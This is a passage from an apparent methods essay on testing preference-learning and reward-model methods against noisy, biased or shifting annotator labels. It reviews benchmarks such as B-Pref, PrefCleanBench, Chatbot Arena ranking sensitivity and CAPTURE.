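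The researcher should set the pass criteria before training. A reasonable rule would require that, in at least four of five seeds, a method stay within two points of its clean accuracy under all three kinds of flips and adopt the new preference within 15 steps of the reversal. For advice requests, the researcher should compare the share of detailed answers with that of policies trained on clean labels, not with exactly 50 percent. Even with 10,000 clean labels on advice, chance error in the reward can move that share to about 60 percent at λ = 0.05.

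The constant-lean version of the test can't have a pass mark for methods that see only the labels, because annotators who make no errors could produce the same labels. For example, a penalty on long answers would do well on this version but would resist a true reversal of preference towards detail. For label-only methods, this version only measures how much damage the lean does.

A pass mark is reasonable for a method that has outside information. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* includes a comparison method that learns from a small trusted set of 256 or 512 pairs. If a third of 256 trusted pairs were advice requests, a lean of 14 points would be about 2.6 standard errors, which is large enough to notice. But three language models had checked the trusted pairs, so any lean that all three shared would remain in the trusted set.

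### How the results can mislead

Suppose the researcher has only noisy test labels, 25 percent of them flipped at random. A model that is 90 percent accurate agrees with a test label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

If 25 percent of the test labels are flipped at random, a model that is 90 percent accurate would score 70 percent, and a perfect model would score only 75 percent. A model that is 80 percent accurate would score 65 percent, so the flips halve the difference between the 90 percent and 80 percent models. Detecting that difference then takes roughly four times as many test pairs.

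*TamilEOT* (2026), a study of software that detects when a Tamil speaker on the phone has finished a turn, reports such a ceiling next to its results. Two sources of labels agreed on 62.3 percent of the test items, and the labels on those items were 99.3 percent accurate. The labels on the other items were 93.5 percent accurate, which made overall accuracy 97.1 percent. The best model scored 86.1 percent, so label errors weren't limiting its score. The accuracy estimates are based on one listener's judgments of 197 clips, and three of those judgments turned out to be wrong.

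This kind of ceiling assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in the test labels, and a lean breaks that assumption. If the test labels share the training data's lean, a model that always favours detailed answers agrees with 64 percent of the labels on advice requests, while a better model that favours neither type agrees with only 50 percent.

Flipping labels in an existing human dataset creates another problem, because some of the flips correct mistakes. If 20 percent of the original labels are wrong, then 20 percent of random flips will correct a wrong label. Flipping 25 percent of the dataset therefore raises the error rate from 20 percent to 35 percent, rather than 45. A similar problem appeared in the recheck of supposedly incorrect mathematics answers.

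Simulated annotators avoid this, but they may not err the way people do. Reversing every label in a block is simple to analyse, but a bad mood is more likely to change only some judgments. Human errors also combine, as when a tired annotator judges by length only on difficult questions. Repeated judgments by the same people, like those in the kidney study, could provide more realistic error rates and durations.

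A method that learns from simulated data may also learn patterns specific to the simulation. To guard against this, Hossain and colleagues reserved one family of text-generating models for the final test, tried their system on *HorizonBench* without further training, and replayed the histories of 40 people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks.

An average score can hide a large drop on one kind of comparison. When Afsharrad and colleagues raised the share of random ratings from 25 to 50 percent, accuracy on RewardBench's safety comparisons fell by less than one point, while accuracy on its reasoning comparisons fell by about ten. At 75 percent random ratings, the reasoning score rose back to 72.4 percent. This rise is hard to explain except by chance, which is another reason to use several seeds.

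### What existing tests cover and leave out

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built an early benchmark around simulated annotators, which they called teachers. The teachers compare short clips of simulated robots that walk or handle objects. One teacher always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Each of the other five departs from this in one way:

- one chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry model,
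- one makes mistakes 10 percent of the time,
- one skips a pair if both clips are bad,
- one calls close pairs equal,
- one gives more weight to the end of a clip.

Lee and colleagues compared the trained robots with robots trained directly on the true reward, running each condition ten times. Both learning methods often performed poorly with the Bradley-Terry teacher and with the teacher who made mistakes. Label smoothing, which treats every label as possibly wrong and resembles conservative DPO, did not help.

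These teachers cover four of the six versions in some form. A teacher that follows the Bradley-Terry model makes more errors on close pairs, and one that gives extra weight to a clip's ending favours behaviour that ends well. But the teachers don't make equal amounts of error, because only the mistake rate is fixed and the number of choices that the other teachers change depends on the task. No teacher has moods that last for a while, and none changes its preferences.

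Researchers still use these teachers. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, trained simulated robots for users who want different speeds or energy use, first with perfect labels and then with noisy B-Pref labels. With 12 users and three seeds, noise lowered their method's user satisfaction score from 0.51 to 0.39 in one of four settings and raised it slightly in the other three. These differences are probably due to chance, since noise shouldn't help, so the test is weak evidence of robustness. Preferences vary between users, but each user's preference stays fixed.

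Cho and colleagues come closer to a matched comparison. They flipped labels either at random or according to the answers' lengths, using the same range of rates for both. The length-dependent flips biased the labels towards shorter answers. With 20 percent random flips, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, won 27.4 percent of comparisons and their own method won 27.8 percent. With length-dependent flips of 20 percent or more, Dr. DPO's reward accuracy fell below that of ordinary DPO. The two results come from different base models and datasets, but they suggest that a method that handles random flips won't necessarily handle biased ones.

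*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduced PrefCleanBench, which tests 13 ways of cleaning preference data before training. Some use a language model as a judge, some reward models, and others rules of thumb such as the complexity of the request. Each method either removes suspect pairs or reverses their labels. Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on four cleaned datasets and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

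The most consistent method scored each pair with six public reward models and removed the pair if more than half of them rated the rejected answer higher. Flipping the labels on those pairs instead worked much worse.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority vote, remove | Majority vote, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
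| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs the vote had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had vague or empty requests, such as a bare greeting, so neither label would be useful. Some had correct labels, so reversing them introduced errors.

Two features of the benchmark may make cleaning look better than it is. For several methods, Yeh and Li tried removing or reversing 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the data and reported the best result. They also report a win-tie rate, which counts ties in favour of the cleaned data, so a rate just above 50 percent doesn't necessarily mean an improvement. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six reward models voted against gave a win-tie rate of 52.5 percent, even though the average reward fell from 6.32 to 3.27.

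Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known correct labels, they can't measure how many errors a method finds or how many good labels it removes. They also did not test what cleaning does when values change. Tests on the six versions could measure both. Suppose the voting reward models learned the old preference and always favour the concise answer for definitions and how-to questions. After the true reversal, the vote removes every label that favours a detailed answer, leaving only labels for concise answers. It removes 80 percent of the labels collected after the change and 20 percent of those from before it. A test of a cleaning method should therefore report separate removal rates for labels from before and after the reversal.

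Noise in the final evaluation can also change which model appears best. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, vote between answers from two unnamed AI models, and the site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two (0.003 percent) moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another.

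In both votes, the second-placed model lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. If a model should beat an opponent 90 percent of the time, removing a loss to that opponent moves its score about nine times as much as removing a win. Huang and colleagues also chose these votes for their effect, and removing two votes at random would almost certainly have left the order unchanged. The result shows that the top two models were nearly tied, but it doesn't show that errors in 0.003 percent of votes would ruin a ranking. On MT-bench, a smaller set of expert votes on carefully chosen questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74 percent.

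*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) tested random errors by replacing some Chatbot Arena votes with random ones and tracking the rankings of three models. With 10 percent random votes, two models moved five places. One of these had dropped two places with 5 percent random votes but rose five with 10 percent, so chance probably explains much of the movement.

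Neither study provides a way to tell whether an unusual vote is an error, a minority preference or an early sign of changing tastes. The removal check is still useful for comparing training methods. If one method wins 520 of 1,000 comparisons and the other wins 480, removing 41 of the first method's wins reverses the order. Reporting that number shows how much the conclusion depends on a few judgments.

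The benchmark that Hossain and colleagues built for *CAPTURE* comes closest of the existing tests to covering both noise and value change. It has separate sets of conversations in which the user's preferences stay the same, really change, or only seem to change because of sarcasm, typing errors or weak evidence. Another set contains false preferences planted by an attacker. An assistant that relied on the most recent statements accepted 85.7 percent of the real changes, but also 41.2 percent of the apparent ones. One that never updated accepted no changes of either kind. *CAPTURE* itself accepted 83.5 percent of the real changes and 8.9 percent of the apparent ones.

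This benchmark tests what an assistant stores in its memory, not what a reward model learns from choices. A user can tell an assistant directly that a preference has changed, for example by saying "I now want short summaries." A training method has to infer that change from many choices in which annotators pick the shorter answer.
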